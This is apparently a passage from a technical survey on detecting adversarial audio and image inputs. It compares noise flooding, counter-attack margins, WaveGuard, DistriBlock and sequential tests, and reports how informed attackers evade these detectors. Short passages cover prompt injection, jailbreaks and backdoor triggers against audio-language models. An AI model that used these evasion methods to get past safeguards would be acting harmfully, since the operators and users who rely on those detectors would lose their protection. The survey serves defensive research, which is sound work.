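Random noise sometimes detects attacks better than a directed search does. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) add random noise to an image, measure how much the outputs of individual neurons change, and pass these changes to a small trained classifier. On one CIFAR-10 model, this method had an AUROC of 0.996 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 0.918 for attack as defense. Against an attack that heavily alters a few pixels, attack as defense did better, with 0.989 compared with 0.910 for the noise method. Noise evidently has effects inside the network that a detector using only the label would miss, but measuring them requires even more access to the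 model than computing a gradient does. Pu and colleagues also tested their method on speaker recognition, but did not compare it with attack as defense there.

### Measuring the size of the change

Attackdist, a detector from 2021, measures how far the search moved the input instead of how many steps it took. According to Morimoto and colleagues, it relies on the assumption that the original attack made close to the smallest possible change and so left the input near a decision boundary. A further attack should then need a much smaller change than it would on a benign input.

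Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved a version of this for Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers. Their detector runs the same attack again and uses the size of the second alteration as the score. The proof covers networks built from linear pieces and alterations measured by Euclidean length, and has three steps:

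1. If the first attack succeeds and runs for long enough, it converges to a point on the decision boundary.
2. A second attack with small enough steps stays close to that point until the label flips. Its alteration is at most eight times as long as the distance that remained between the first attack's result and the boundary point.
3. As the first attack runs longer, this distance shrinks to zero, while benign inputs keep their margins. The AUROC therefore approaches 1.

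So the more carefully this attacker minimises the alteration, the easier the attack is to detect. In practice, with 1,000 iterations for each attack, the AUROC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet when both attacks minimised the alteration's Euclidean length. It ranged from 0.892 to 0.997 when Rottmann and colleagues varied how each attack measured size. They caution that the argument may not extend to attacks that do not minimise the alteration.

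The second attack usually also undid the first. Of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with the Euclidean version, 4,997 returned to their original label, as did 486 of 500 ImageNet photographs. The proof does not guarantee this when there are more than two labels.

### Recovering the original word

Morimoto and colleagues built a method around this side effect. They take an input that another detector has flagged and push it in the direction that makes its current label less likely. When the label changes, they report the new one as the original. They tried three searches: BIM, DeepFool and a form of FGSM that calculates the gradient once and then moves further and further in that direction. The last resembles noise flooding, but uses a single direction calculated from the gradient instead of fresh random noise.

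Their speech test used BC-ResNet-8, a small neural network, and ten words from the Speech Commands dataset. For each attack, they chose 1,000 clips, 100 per word, that the network labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table gives the results with the DeepFool search. The other two searches recovered a share of words within 0.2 percentage points of DeepFool's.

| Attack | Original word recovered | Mean size of the change needed |
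|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.9% | 0.052 |
| BIM | 99.8% | 0.036 |
| DeepFool | 99.8% | 0.098 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.011 |
| Saliency map (alters a few influential values) | 100% | 0.094 |

For these attacks, the gradient nearly always points back towards the right word. But the experiment included no benign clips, so it does not show whether they would need larger changes than adversarial clips, as a detector requires. All five attacks were white-box. Morimoto and colleagues tried one black-box attack on speech but dropped it because it succeeded only 0.3% of the time. They report no running times and no separate results for targeted attacks on speech.

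Targeted attacks did make recovery harder on images. When FGSM aimed for the label that the CIFAR-10 classifier ranked second, the method recovered about 96% of the original labels. Recovery fell to 27% for the third-ranked label and 12% for the fifth. Against slower attacks that make smaller alterations, the method still recovered about 85% at the fifth label. The search looks for the smallest change that alters the current label, so if another label lies between the planted one and the original, it ends up at that label instead.

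Morimoto and colleagues also compared their directed search with a majority vote over 25 copies of an image, each with random noise added. On CIFAR-10, the vote recovered 82% of the labels changed by Carlini and Wagner's attack at the best noise level, but only 15% at a level ten times higher. The directed search recovered practically all of them, and its settings barely affected the result. On MNIST, the vote recovered 99.9% at its best noise level. A flat boundary cannot explain such high rates, so Morimoto and colleagues infer that the adversarial region bulges into the original label's region, like the narrow pockets described by Roth and colleagues.

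False alarms do more harm with this method than with a plain detector. If a plain detector wrongly flags someone saying "stop", a cautious system can ask them to repeat it, but the recovery method would push the clip across a boundary and return a different word.

### When the margin is a poor guide

A heavily altered input can still be close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, LocalSearch, a black-box attack that changes a few pixels at a time, made alterations about 37 times as large as those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The DeepFool search needed an average change of only 0.019 to alter the label of LocalSearch's examples, about a tenth of the 0.196 it needed for unattacked images. LocalSearch stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples end up fairly close to a boundary even though it does not minimise the alteration. The genetic attack on speech that Rajaratnam and Kalita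 used might behave similarly, but none of these experiments included it.

Attacks that continue after the label has changed are harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues used a setting in Carlini and Wagner's image attack that makes the model more confident in the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0 to 8 increased the number of iterations needed to flip the examples from 1.4 to 34, but also made the alteration about 2.4 times as large. An attack played through a loudspeaker needs a similar margin to still work after the room distorts the sound. Roth and colleagues' PGD examples were slightly further from the boundary than natural images, so a detector that looks for small margins would be more likely to flag the natural images.

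Benign inputs can also be close to a decision boundary. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80.3% accuracy, BIM-based attack as defense had an AUROC of 0.71 against FGSM, and Zhao and colleagues attributed this to benign images also being easy to flip. On a more accurate model, the AUROC was 0.90. But against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUROC was lower on the more accurate model (0.918 versus 0.998), so accuracy cannot fully explain the differences. Benign speech that is mumbled or noisy probably causes the same difficulty.

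*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* instead flags inputs that take too many steps, on the assumption that natural images lie close to a decision boundary. In its ImageNet tests, natural images and ordinary adversarial images took about the same number of steps to reach a randomly chosen label, and only adversarial images built to withstand random noise took more.

The two approaches contradict each other less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues' gradient searches mostly accept any new label, and the nearest new label for an adversarial example is often the original input's label. They estimated margins on MNIST and found that benign images had about 75 times the margin of adversarial ones when any new label counted, but only 20 times when the search had to reach the least likely label. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were 4.8 and 2.9. A defender should therefore let the search cross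 the nearest boundary, whichever label lies beyond it.

### The difficulty with whole transcripts

That advice works badly for full recognisers. A ten-word classifier can switch to only nine other labels, all of them real mistakes, but a transcript can change to almost any string of letters. A search that accepts any change to the transcript will find the smallest change to the audio that produces one, often at a word that was already uncertain, so a benign recording may look as fragile as an adversarial one.

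The defender could require a larger change, such as a word error rate above 50%. But many different transcripts would meet that condition, and the margin formula needs the score of one particular rival. The search could instead lower the likelihood of the current transcript until the output has changed enough. The defender could still count the steps, but the search would no longer be directed toward the nearest boundary where the change is large enough.

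Applying the formula to individual frames of audio does not solve the problem either. It can estimate the smallest change that would replace the top token in one frame, but replacing that token may not change the transcript. In DeepSpeech's greedy decoding, for example, the token sequences "h, h, e" and "h, blank, e" both become "he".

Recovering the original transcript is likely to be even harder. If an attacker has planted "open the front door", the nearest different output is probably "open a front door", not what the speaker said. The failures on targeted images were similar, with other labels lying in between, but a sentence has far more intermediate outputs. The search would have to continue through many of them with no clear point at which to stop, and each step would need another backward pass through the recogniser.

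## Whether the detectors hold against an attacker who knows of them

Researchers measured most published detection rates on attacks designed without regard to the detector. An attacker who knows of the detector can use any of those attacks or look for one that gets past it. The detector's security is therefore the lowest detection rate across all attacks that fool the model and are quiet enough for the attacker's purpose. The rate measured on one such attack is only an upper limit on that value.

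An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector in order to evade it. If one succeeds in a test with a certain amount of noise, a better one might need less, so the reported amount is an upper limit on the noise needed to evade the detector.

In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini argue that security against unaware attackers is not useful, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Keeping the defence's details secret may not help much either, because in their experience, defences that fail against attackers with full access to the system also tend to fail against attackers without it.

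### Noise flooding and its closest relatives

Rajaratnam and Kalita tested noise flooding only against the unmodified genetic attack and acknowledged that their results do not show that it is secure against more complex attacks. They thought that combining frequency bands might add a little security, but noted that adaptive attacks had already bypassed combinations of weak defences for images. They left it to future work to make flooding withstand adaptive attacks, or at least make those attacks more noticeable.

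No later study appears to have tested flooding against an attack designed to evade it. In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues state that all existing detectors are vulnerable to informed attackers. But they tested flooding only against ordinary attacks, so the evidence on whether it withstands informed attackers is indirect.

Some evidence comes from pixel deflection, the image defence that inspired flooding. Prakash and colleagues deliberately made it non-differentiable so that an attacker could not compute gradients through it directly. Athalye and Carlini still reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. They also made the classifier output a label of their choice for 97% of images. Because the defence is random, they counted a success only if the chosen label appeared in nine out of ten runs. However,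 an attack on flooding would have to withstand a range of noise levels, not just one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the designers had run adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences and substantially reduced their accuracy. The set included Roth and colleagues' noise test for images, the defence from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, and EMPIR, which combines image classifiers running at different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues hold that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, but they do not conclude that the underlying ideas are worthless.

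Temporal dependency was the only speech defence among the thirteen. Yang and colleagues reported that it resisted adaptive attacks that defeated four simpler audio transformations. Hussain and colleagues point out that the attacker in that test had only partial knowledge of the detector. They also cite a later re-evaluation in which attacks fooled it every time with very little added noise. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues cite a separate 2020 study in which Zhang and colleagues also evaded it.

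### Probes that make evasion louder

Hussain and colleagues tested their detector, WaveGuard, against an attacker with complete knowledge of it. The attacker tried to make DeepSpeech return the planted sentence for both the recording and the copy altered by the probe. The table gives the largest change the attacker made to any sample, averaged over recordings and in 16-bit units, and the loudness of the attacker's changes relative to the speech. AUROC had been at least 0.99 for every probe against the ordinary version of the attack.

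| Probe | Largest change | Relative loudness | Planted sentence survives the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
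| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |

The attacker got past filtering, quantisation and downsampling with alterations more than 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. Filtering offered almost no protection, since evading it made the alteration only 1.2 decibels louder. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding still worked well against alterations 29 decibels quieter than the speech, and failed completely only when the alteration's peak was about a sixth or a seventh as high as the speech's. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to the way these two probes rebuild the sound from features that matter to human hearing or speech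 production. An alteration has to change those features to survive the rebuilding, which makes it hard to hide.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the adversarial recordings changed less than benign ones. With quantisation, a defender could have detected many of them by flagging recordings that changed unusually little. An attacker who knew of this rule could try to imitate the ordinary amount of change, but combining probes might make that difficult. *STEP* (2026) suggests a similar difficulty for audio backdoors, a related threat in which a hidden trigger sound activates behaviour trained into a model. A trigger that withstands distortion tends to dominate when the detector mixes the recording with other sounds, which exposes it. *STEP* leaves testing against informed attackers to future work.

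WaveGuard's results probably overstate how hard the detector is to evade. Hussain and colleagues designed both the detector and the attack, and Tramèr and colleagues, who examined thirteen other defences, found that the designers' own tests had been too weak in every case. The attack's quality clearly mattered here, because a cruder version failed completely against mel inversion and linear predictive coding. The test also covered only one recogniser.

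### Combining detectors

In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues attacked four detectors on three German recognisers based on wav2vec 2.0: their own precision-based detector, DistriBlock, and two combinations of these. The first combination uses the precision score with DistriBlock's average entropy, and the second uses the average entropy at each of three numerical precisions. The ordinary attack had a segmental signal-to-noise ratio of 19 to 20 decibels. This measure averages the ratio over short stretches of the recording and matches human hearing better than a single overall ratio.

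| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, informed attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-varying prediction | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| Precision score and entropy | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Entropy at three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

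All the informed attacks produced exactly the planted sentence. Evading precision-varying prediction alone reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by only 1.0 to 2.4 decibels, so that detector's good results against ordinary attacks are weak evidence of its security. Combining the detectors did not restore detection, but it made evasion much noisier. Against the second combination, the alteration had nearly as much energy as the speech, and slightly more on one recogniser.

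Pizarro and colleagues conclude that people would easily notice such attacks, although they did not run a listening test. Even if the noise is audible, it helps the defender only if someone is listening or another program checks for it.

*DistriBlock* (2023) had already tried such a check. Pizarro and colleagues attacked several versions of the detector on seven recognisers and reduced its average accuracy to between 45% and 61% (guessing would give 50%). The attack on the simplest version lowered the segmental signal-to-noise ratio from between 15 and 32 decibels to between −12 and 4. They then passed every recording through a denoising filter and compared the transcripts before and after. This separated the adversarial recordings from clean benign ones with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on the version of the detector. When the benign recordings were noisy, the accuracy was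 86% to 95%.

However, the 88% to 97% result was obtained against an attacker who did not know about the filter, which is itself a fixed probe. WaveGuard's filter was the easiest of its probes to evade, though the two filters differ and an attacker here would have to get past DistriBlock at the same time.

An attacker may not need the noise that the filter relied on. Pizarro and colleagues also tried quieter attacks, and most of these left DistriBlock's AUROC high. But one version reduced it to 0.47 on the Italian recogniser at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.6 decibels, compared with −1.5 for the main attack. On an English recogniser, it reduced the AUROC to 0.53 at 9.5 decibels, compared with 0.2 decibels for the main attack. They report the filter's accuracy only for the main attack.

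Evading a detector can also make an attack less effective rather than louder. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that inspects the internal attention patterns of models that respond directly to audio. Against an attacker who knew of the detector, its recall fell to 69%, with 90% precision, while the paper's measure of attack success dropped by no more than 0.10.

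### Randomness and missing gradients as protection

One could reply that noise flooding is harder to attack than these detectors. It draws new noise at every level, so the attacker cannot know what noise will be added to the recording. Its score comes from a search that stops when the output changes, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

These properties can make an attack require more computation, but the evidence suggests they do not prevent it. Pixel deflection had both and still failed completely. Quantisation is non-differentiable, yet it was among the easier WaveGuard probes to evade. Precision-varying prediction computes its score from decoded transcripts, and decoding is also non-differentiable, but the informed attack succeeded every time. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied with existing tools, though each attack needed careful adjustment.

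An attacker can't predict the individual noise values but can know how the detector generates them, and so can prepare for typical noise. Attackers who play audio through loudspeakers prepare for rooms they have never seen in the same way. Mehlman and colleagues' noise defence, for example, protected transcripts less well once the attacker allowed for its randomness, although it still helped.

Under the flat-boundary model, an attacker could evade flooding with only a small change to the recording. In the earlier calculation, raising a one-second clip's margin from 200 to 2,000 raised its median flooding score from 450 to 2,350. To do this, an attacker has to move the recording another 1,800 units away from the boundary, which is only about 14 units per sample when spread evenly over 16,000 samples. The change can be this small because the attacker, unlike the detector, can aim all of it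 in the useful direction.

Real speech models are probably less favourable to the attacker. If adversarial examples lie in narrow pockets, as Roth and colleagues found for images, the attacker may have no room to move one that far from the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's noise-resistant examples needed an alteration about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the peak height. This is a substantial increase, though much smaller than the one WaveGuard's best probes required.

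Randomness can help an attacker who can retry. In the same flat-boundary example, the clip with a margin of 200 scored 700 or more in 11% of runs. If a service flags every clip that scores below 700 but allows unlimited attempts, an attacker who submits that clip ten times has a 69% chance of getting it through at least once. The service could prevent this by blocking users after a few flagged clips, but it might also block honest users whose clips it wrongly flags.

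### Attacks that already survive noise

An attack can undermine a query-based detector without targeting it if the planted output survives noise as well as the transcription of benign speech does, because the detector relies on the planted output being more fragile. Attacks built for loudspeaker playback come closest to this. In Park and colleagues' comparison, they got past some probes but not others, so withstanding one kind of disturbance does not guarantee withstanding another. However, an attacker who knows which disturbance the detector uses can prepare for it.

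Recent attacks on audio-language models differ widely in how well they survive noise. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* tested this by adding noise to finished adversarial recordings that had not been designed to withstand it, using 23 test requests on each of three models.

| Model | Attack success, no added noise | Noise at 20 dB | Noise at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 70% | 74% | 65% |
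| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87% | 30% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78% | 52% | 26% |

With so few requests, a single success changes a result by about four percentage points, so the differences for Phi-4 are not meaningful. The same kind of attack was thus stable on one model and fragile on the other two. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports that one version of its attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after compression or another audio distortion. Checking whether mild disturbance changes the output would be a poor way to detect such attacks.

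In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a more fragile attack, which makes speech language models produce excessively long responses. It survived small amounts of random noise but gradually weakened once the noise was about as large as the attack's own change to the audio. They limited that change to one ten-thousandth of full scale, or about 3 units in 16-bit audio if they used the usual scaling. The first level of noise flooding, at 50 units, is about 15 times as large. Flooding might therefore detect this attack easily if it treated a large change in response length as a flip, but Cheng and colleagues warn that informed attackers could adapt to defences that alter the audio.

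## Number of queries and measured running time

### Counting the queries

After the run that gives the original prediction, one flooding score takes at most ε_max/s queries, rounded up, where ε_max is the maximum noise level and s is the step size. Rajaratnam and Kalita used a step size of 50 but did not report ε_max, so the query limit in their experiment is unknown. With that step size, the limit would be 656 queries if ε_max were 32,767, the largest value a 16-bit sample can have, and 100 if ε_max were 5,000.

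The five-band ensemble runs five searches, one with unfiltered noise and one in each of four bands. The searches can share the original prediction, but the query limit is five times as high. The ensemble probably also takes more than five times as many queries as unfiltered flooding on a typical clip, because filtered noise is weaker and a search within one band usually has to reach higher levels. Under the flat-boundary formula, a clip with a margin of 1,000 takes a median of 27 queries with unfiltered noise and, if the boundary is equally sensitive to all four bands, 47 in each band. The five medians add up to 215 queries, about eight times as many as the unfiltered search alone.

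Benign recordings take the most queries because more noise is needed to change the model's output, and a recording whose output never changes uses every query up to the limit. They also make up nearly all the traffic of an ordinary service. If one recording in a hundred is an attack, and an attack takes 9 queries and a benign recording 47, as in the earlier worked example, benign recordings account for 99.8% of the queries. Detecting attacks sooner would therefore barely reduce the total, so a defender who wants to run far fewer queries has to clear benign recordings sooner.

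The table compares the detectors described so far. Each full run includes decoding, so the last column counts only additional runs of the decoder alone.

| Detector | Full runs, including the original | Backward passes | Extra decoder runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise flooding, one score | 1 + up to ⌈ε_max/s⌉ | 0 | 0 |
| Noise flooding, five scores | 1 + up to 5⌈ε_max/s⌉ | 0 | 0 |
| Noise at one level, or one filter or codec | 2 | 0 | 0 |
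| Temporal dependency | 1, and 1 on part of the recording | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated echo, four copies | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision-varying prediction, three formats | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit noising, four draws | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| DistriBlock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed search with BIM | 1 + 1 per step | 1 per step | 0 |
| Directed search with DeepFool | 1 + 1 per step | 1 per label per step | 0 |

The entries use different units. A backward pass takes at least roughly as much arithmetic as a forward run, so a directed search of 65 steps, the average for benign CIFAR-10 images with BIM, takes at least as much arithmetic as about 130 queries. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of iterations rises with the time an attack takes, but only within a single attack. The saliency-map attack, for example, looks for the best pair of input values to change at each step, and a one-second clip has about 128 million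 pairs of samples.

A decoder run can take much less computation than a full run, but it still adds to the running time, especially with a wide beam search and a language model. Park and colleagues chose four draws to limit the extra computation, although eight draws reduced the errors on loudspeaker recordings from ten to four in 1,000. They argue that logit noising has less overhead than its rivals but give no running times.

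In the original flooding experiment, which tested one attack on a ten-word classifier, a detector that makes a single extra query did about as well as flooding's full search. Rajaratnam and Kalita took this detector from their earlier work. It compresses the clip once with Speex, a speech codec, and checks whether the label changes. The Speex detector had an F1 score of 0.910, compared with 0.914 for unfiltered flooding, a difference well within sampling error. It caught fewer attacks (88.5% compared with 93.1%), but its precision was higher (93.7% compared with 89.8%).

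### Measured running times

In *Precision-Varying Prediction*, Pizarro and colleagues timed flooding and their detector on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Flooding took 7.36 seconds per recording, and their detector took 0.08 seconds for all three number formats combined. The recogniser was a CTC model based on wav2vec 2.0. Like DeepSpeech, it scores every frame of the audio in one pass.

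For *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues measured how long seven recognisers took to transcribe 100 clips on the same type of card, with and without the neural-network version of their detector. The table gives the times per clip.

| Recogniser | Transcription alone | Added by the detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 0.133 s | 0.014 s | 11% |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 0.137 s | 0.013 s | 9% |
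| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.321 s | 0.026 s | 8% |
| Transformer, English | 0.635 s | 0.032 s | 5% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, English with language model | 0.464 s | 0.019 s | 4% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, English | 0.557 s | 0.023 s | 4% |
| Convolutional and recurrent, Italian | 0.530 s | 0.004 s | 1% |

On average, the detector added about 0.02 seconds to a transcription time of 0.40 seconds. The paper gives only one total per recogniser, so the differences in added time between recognisers may partly be measurement noise. But even the largest added time is small compared with the time for a second run of the recogniser, which any detector that probes with an altered recording needs.

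The time per query varied almost fivefold between recognisers. The two wav2vec 2.0 models were the fastest, probably because the others generate their transcripts one token at a time. Flooding might therefore take much longer on a transformer than the 7.36 seconds measured on a CTC model. If it needed the same number of queries and each took 4.7 times as long (the ratio estimated for the English transformer from the two tables of timings), it would take about 35 seconds.

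### How many queries took 7.36 seconds

Pizarro and colleagues do not report how many queries flooding made, and the timings do not allow a reliable estimate. Dividing flooding's 7.36 seconds by the 0.13 seconds that a wav2vec 2.0 model took per clip in the *DistriBlock* test gives about 55 queries. Runs in precision-varying prediction took an average of a third of 0.08 seconds each, and dividing by that time gives about 275.

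Both estimates could be wrong. The *DistriBlock* times come from Mandarin and German models, and the total for 100 clips may include work other than running the model. Two of the three formats in precision-varying prediction use 16-bit numbers, which usually run faster than 32-bit ones. If flooding used 32-bit numbers, each of its queries took longer than the average of the three formats, and the true number of queries was below 275.

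The noise levels provide a weak check, although the step size is unknown. With steps of 50, a search of 55 queries would reach a noise level of 2,750, or 8% of full scale. A search of 275 queries would reach 13,750, or 42% of full scale, which is louder than most recorded speech. Few transcripts would stay the same with that much noise, so a search that long would suggest a smaller step or a very strict definition of a flip.

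The comparison with precision-varying prediction therefore applies to only one configuration of noise flooding. Pizarro and colleagues call the method an "iterative, open-ended search", but Rajaratnam and Kalita's algorithm has a maximum noise level that a defender can set low. A search limited to 13 queries would take between 0.35 and 1.7 seconds at the two speeds above. That is 4 to 21 times as long as precision-varying prediction takes, far below the measured 92 times.

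Pizarro and colleagues do not report the length of the clips they used to time flooding, or how many were adversarial. Both affect the measured time, because longer clips take longer to transcribe and benign clips keep the search running longer. A single average also does not show how long flooding takes on the most stable recordings, which are its slowest cases. A graphics card processes several inputs together more efficiently than one after another, but the timings do not show how much flooding would gain from this.

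### Stopping sooner and taking larger steps

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to stop the search as soon as the score passes the detection threshold. At that point the recording will be classified as benign, and further queries cannot change the verdict. However, the defender no longer gets exact scores for benign recordings, and without them would have to run the model again to raise the threshold later. The tree-based ensembles also use exact scores, so the defender would have to retrain them on scores capped at the threshold.

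The table shows what this and other changes would save under the flat-boundary formula. As in an earlier example, attacked clips have a margin of 200 and benign clips a margin of 1,000. The query counts exclude the original run.

| Procedure | Average queries per benign clip | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 50 until the label flips, threshold 650 | 28 | 89% | 0.7% |
| Steps of 50, stopping at 650 | 13 | 89% | 0.7% |
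| Steps of 50 from 200, stopping at 650 | 10 | 89% | 0.7% |
| Steps of 100, stopping at 900 | 9 | 89% | 5.0% |
| Up to nine draws at level 500, stopping at the first flip | 9 | 92% | 0.2% |

Stopping at the threshold more than halves the number of queries without changing any verdict. Skipping the three faintest noise levels removes another three queries and barely affects detection, because noise that faint flips only about 1% of the attacked clips. A clip whose attack stopped unusually close to the decision boundary might flip at those levels, but it would very probably flip at the louder levels too.

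Larger steps are a worse trade-off. Steps of 100 save one query compared with starting at 200, but false alarms rise from 0.7% to 5%. The search makes fewer attempts in each range of noise levels, so it has to continue to a noise level of 900 to catch the same share of attacks, and the louder noise changes the model's output on more benign clips.

Directed searches can also stop early. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues' threshold was 35 steps with BIM, while the average benign image took 65. Stopping at the threshold would avoid many of those steps and their backward passes.

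### Running the levels together

Because each noise level uses fresh noise, a defender can prepare all the noisy copies in advance and run them as one batch. This shortens the wait if the graphics card has spare capacity, but it slightly increases the total computation, because the model processes the copies with louder noise even when fainter noise has already changed its output.

In the example with a limit of 650, an attacked clip takes 8.8 queries on average when the search runs one level at a time and 13 when it runs as a batch. A benign clip takes about 13 either way. Since most recordings are benign, batching adds negligible work overall. However, it requires memory for 13 copies of the recording at once. It would also bring little benefit on a card that is busy with other users' recordings.

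### Why bisection is unsafe

Bisection would shorten the search, but it works only if a recording that flips at one level also flips at every higher level. With 128 possible levels from 50 to 6,400, a defender would test the middle level first, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat, finding the score after seven queries.

Flooding does not meet this condition, because the noise is random. For the attacked clip with a margin of 200, the chance of a flip at level 3,200 is 46%. In the other 54% of cases, bisection places the score above 3,200 and never tests the lower levels. The clip then looks very stable and passes as benign.

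Drawing one noise pattern and changing only its loudness would solve this problem if the boundary were flat, because a pattern that crosses a flat boundary stays on the far side as it gets louder. With a curved boundary, the pattern could cross back. Even with a flat boundary, half of all patterns push the recording away from it and never cross. The defender could test each pattern together with its negative so that one of the two eventually crosses, but that doubles the number of queries to 14, compared with 13 for an ordinary search that stops at the threshold. The score would also vary more from run to run because it would depend on a single random direction.

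### Sequential statistical tests

A sequential test keeps drawing noise at the same level and decides after each result whether it has enough evidence. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, used one to detect adversarial images. They make small random changes to an image and test whether the share of changes that flip its label is above a threshold r. The defender also chooses a tolerance σ, which sets two reference rates, p₀ = r − σ and p₁ = r + σ. After n probes, of which c have flipped the label, the test computes

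L = p₁ᶜ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶜ / (p₀ᶜ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶜ).

This ratio, L, measures how much more likely the results are under the higher rate than under the lower one. In the usual form of the test, α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and β is the tolerated rate of missed attacks. The test flags the input if L reaches (1 − β)/α, clears it if L falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise draws another probe.

In the last row of the table above, at level 500, the chance of a flip is 24% for the attacked clips and 0.03% for the benign ones. With those as the reference rates, α = 1% and β = 10%, the test flags a clip after a single flip and clears it after nine draws without one. An attacked clip takes fewer than four draws on average. This saving depends on knowing both rates, however, and a defender who has not seen the attack does not know the higher one.

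A defender who can only set a threshold needs more queries. Suppose r is 10%, σ is 5% and both error rates are 5%. By the standard approximation, a very stable recording that flips 1% of the time takes about 30 queries, and one close to the threshold takes about 70. If the defender halves σ to make the test more discriminating, these rise to about 60 and 300. The test eventually stops, but the number of queries has no fixed maximum. A service would have to impose one and give up the error guarantee for recordings that reach it.

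Wang and colleagues describe calculating the ratio only when a probe changes the label. Benign inputs would then need many probes, because the test could not accept one as benign until a probe had changed its label. With their faintest changes to handwritten digits, an average of 0.13% of probes changed a benign image's label, or about one in 770. Recalculating the ratio after every probe avoids this wait.

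They also recommend faint changes because the ratio of adversarial to benign flip rates is highest for these. Judging by their figures, somewhat stronger changes may suit a service with mostly benign traffic better. The table uses their average rates for digits under FGSM as the two reference rates and sets both error rates at 5%. The last column is calculated from the standard approximation.

| Size of the random change | Benign flip rate | Adversarial flip rate | Expected queries to test a benign image |
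|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 4.9% | 61 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 14.8% | 34 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 19.3% | 38 |

The smallest changes rarely flip the classification, even for adversarial images, so a long run of queries without a flip is only weak evidence that an image is clean. Medium-sized changes allow a decision in about half as many queries.

*Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) describes a related detector that alters the model instead of the input. It makes slightly damaged copies of an image classifier, for instance by inverting the activation of a few neurons, and discards copies with less than 90% of the original accuracy. A sequential test then runs the image through one copy after another. The detector caught 96.4% of adversarial digits with an average of 74.1 copies and 90.6% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with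 an average of 86.1. Both averages exceed the rough estimate of 55 queries for flooding, so a sequential test does not necessarily keep the number of queries low. The defender also has to store the altered models or create them when needed.

The error limits in both detectors apply to the flip rate, not to whether someone has tampered with the input, so a benign recording that flips often will be flagged however many probes the test makes. In the model-mutation experiment, ordinary images that the classifier got wrong flipped about as often as attacked ones, at 40% compared with 28% to 56% on CIFAR-10 with the strongest mutations. Wang and colleagues count such images as adversarial, so flagging them is not a mistake in their detection rates. A speech service probably would consider it a mistake to flag a benign recording that its model got wrong, since nobody has attacked the user.

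### Sending only doubtful recordings to the search

A defender can also run a fast detector on every recording and reserve the slower search for those it flags. If the first detector takes c₁ seconds and flags a share q of the recordings for a second detector that takes c₂ seconds, the average time per recording is c₁ + qc₂ seconds. With 0.02 seconds for DistriBlock, 7.36 seconds for flooding and 5% of recordings flagged, the average is 0.39 seconds, about a nineteenth of the time for flooding every recording. If 25% were flagged, the average would be 1.86 seconds.

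An attack that the first detector clears never reaches the second. The defender therefore has to set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack, which increases the share of recordings sent to the second detector. An informed attacker also has to evade only the first detector, but would have to evade both if the system ran both on every recording. Running the second detector on a random sample of cleared recordings would reveal some of these attacks, and the added computation would be proportional to the sample size.

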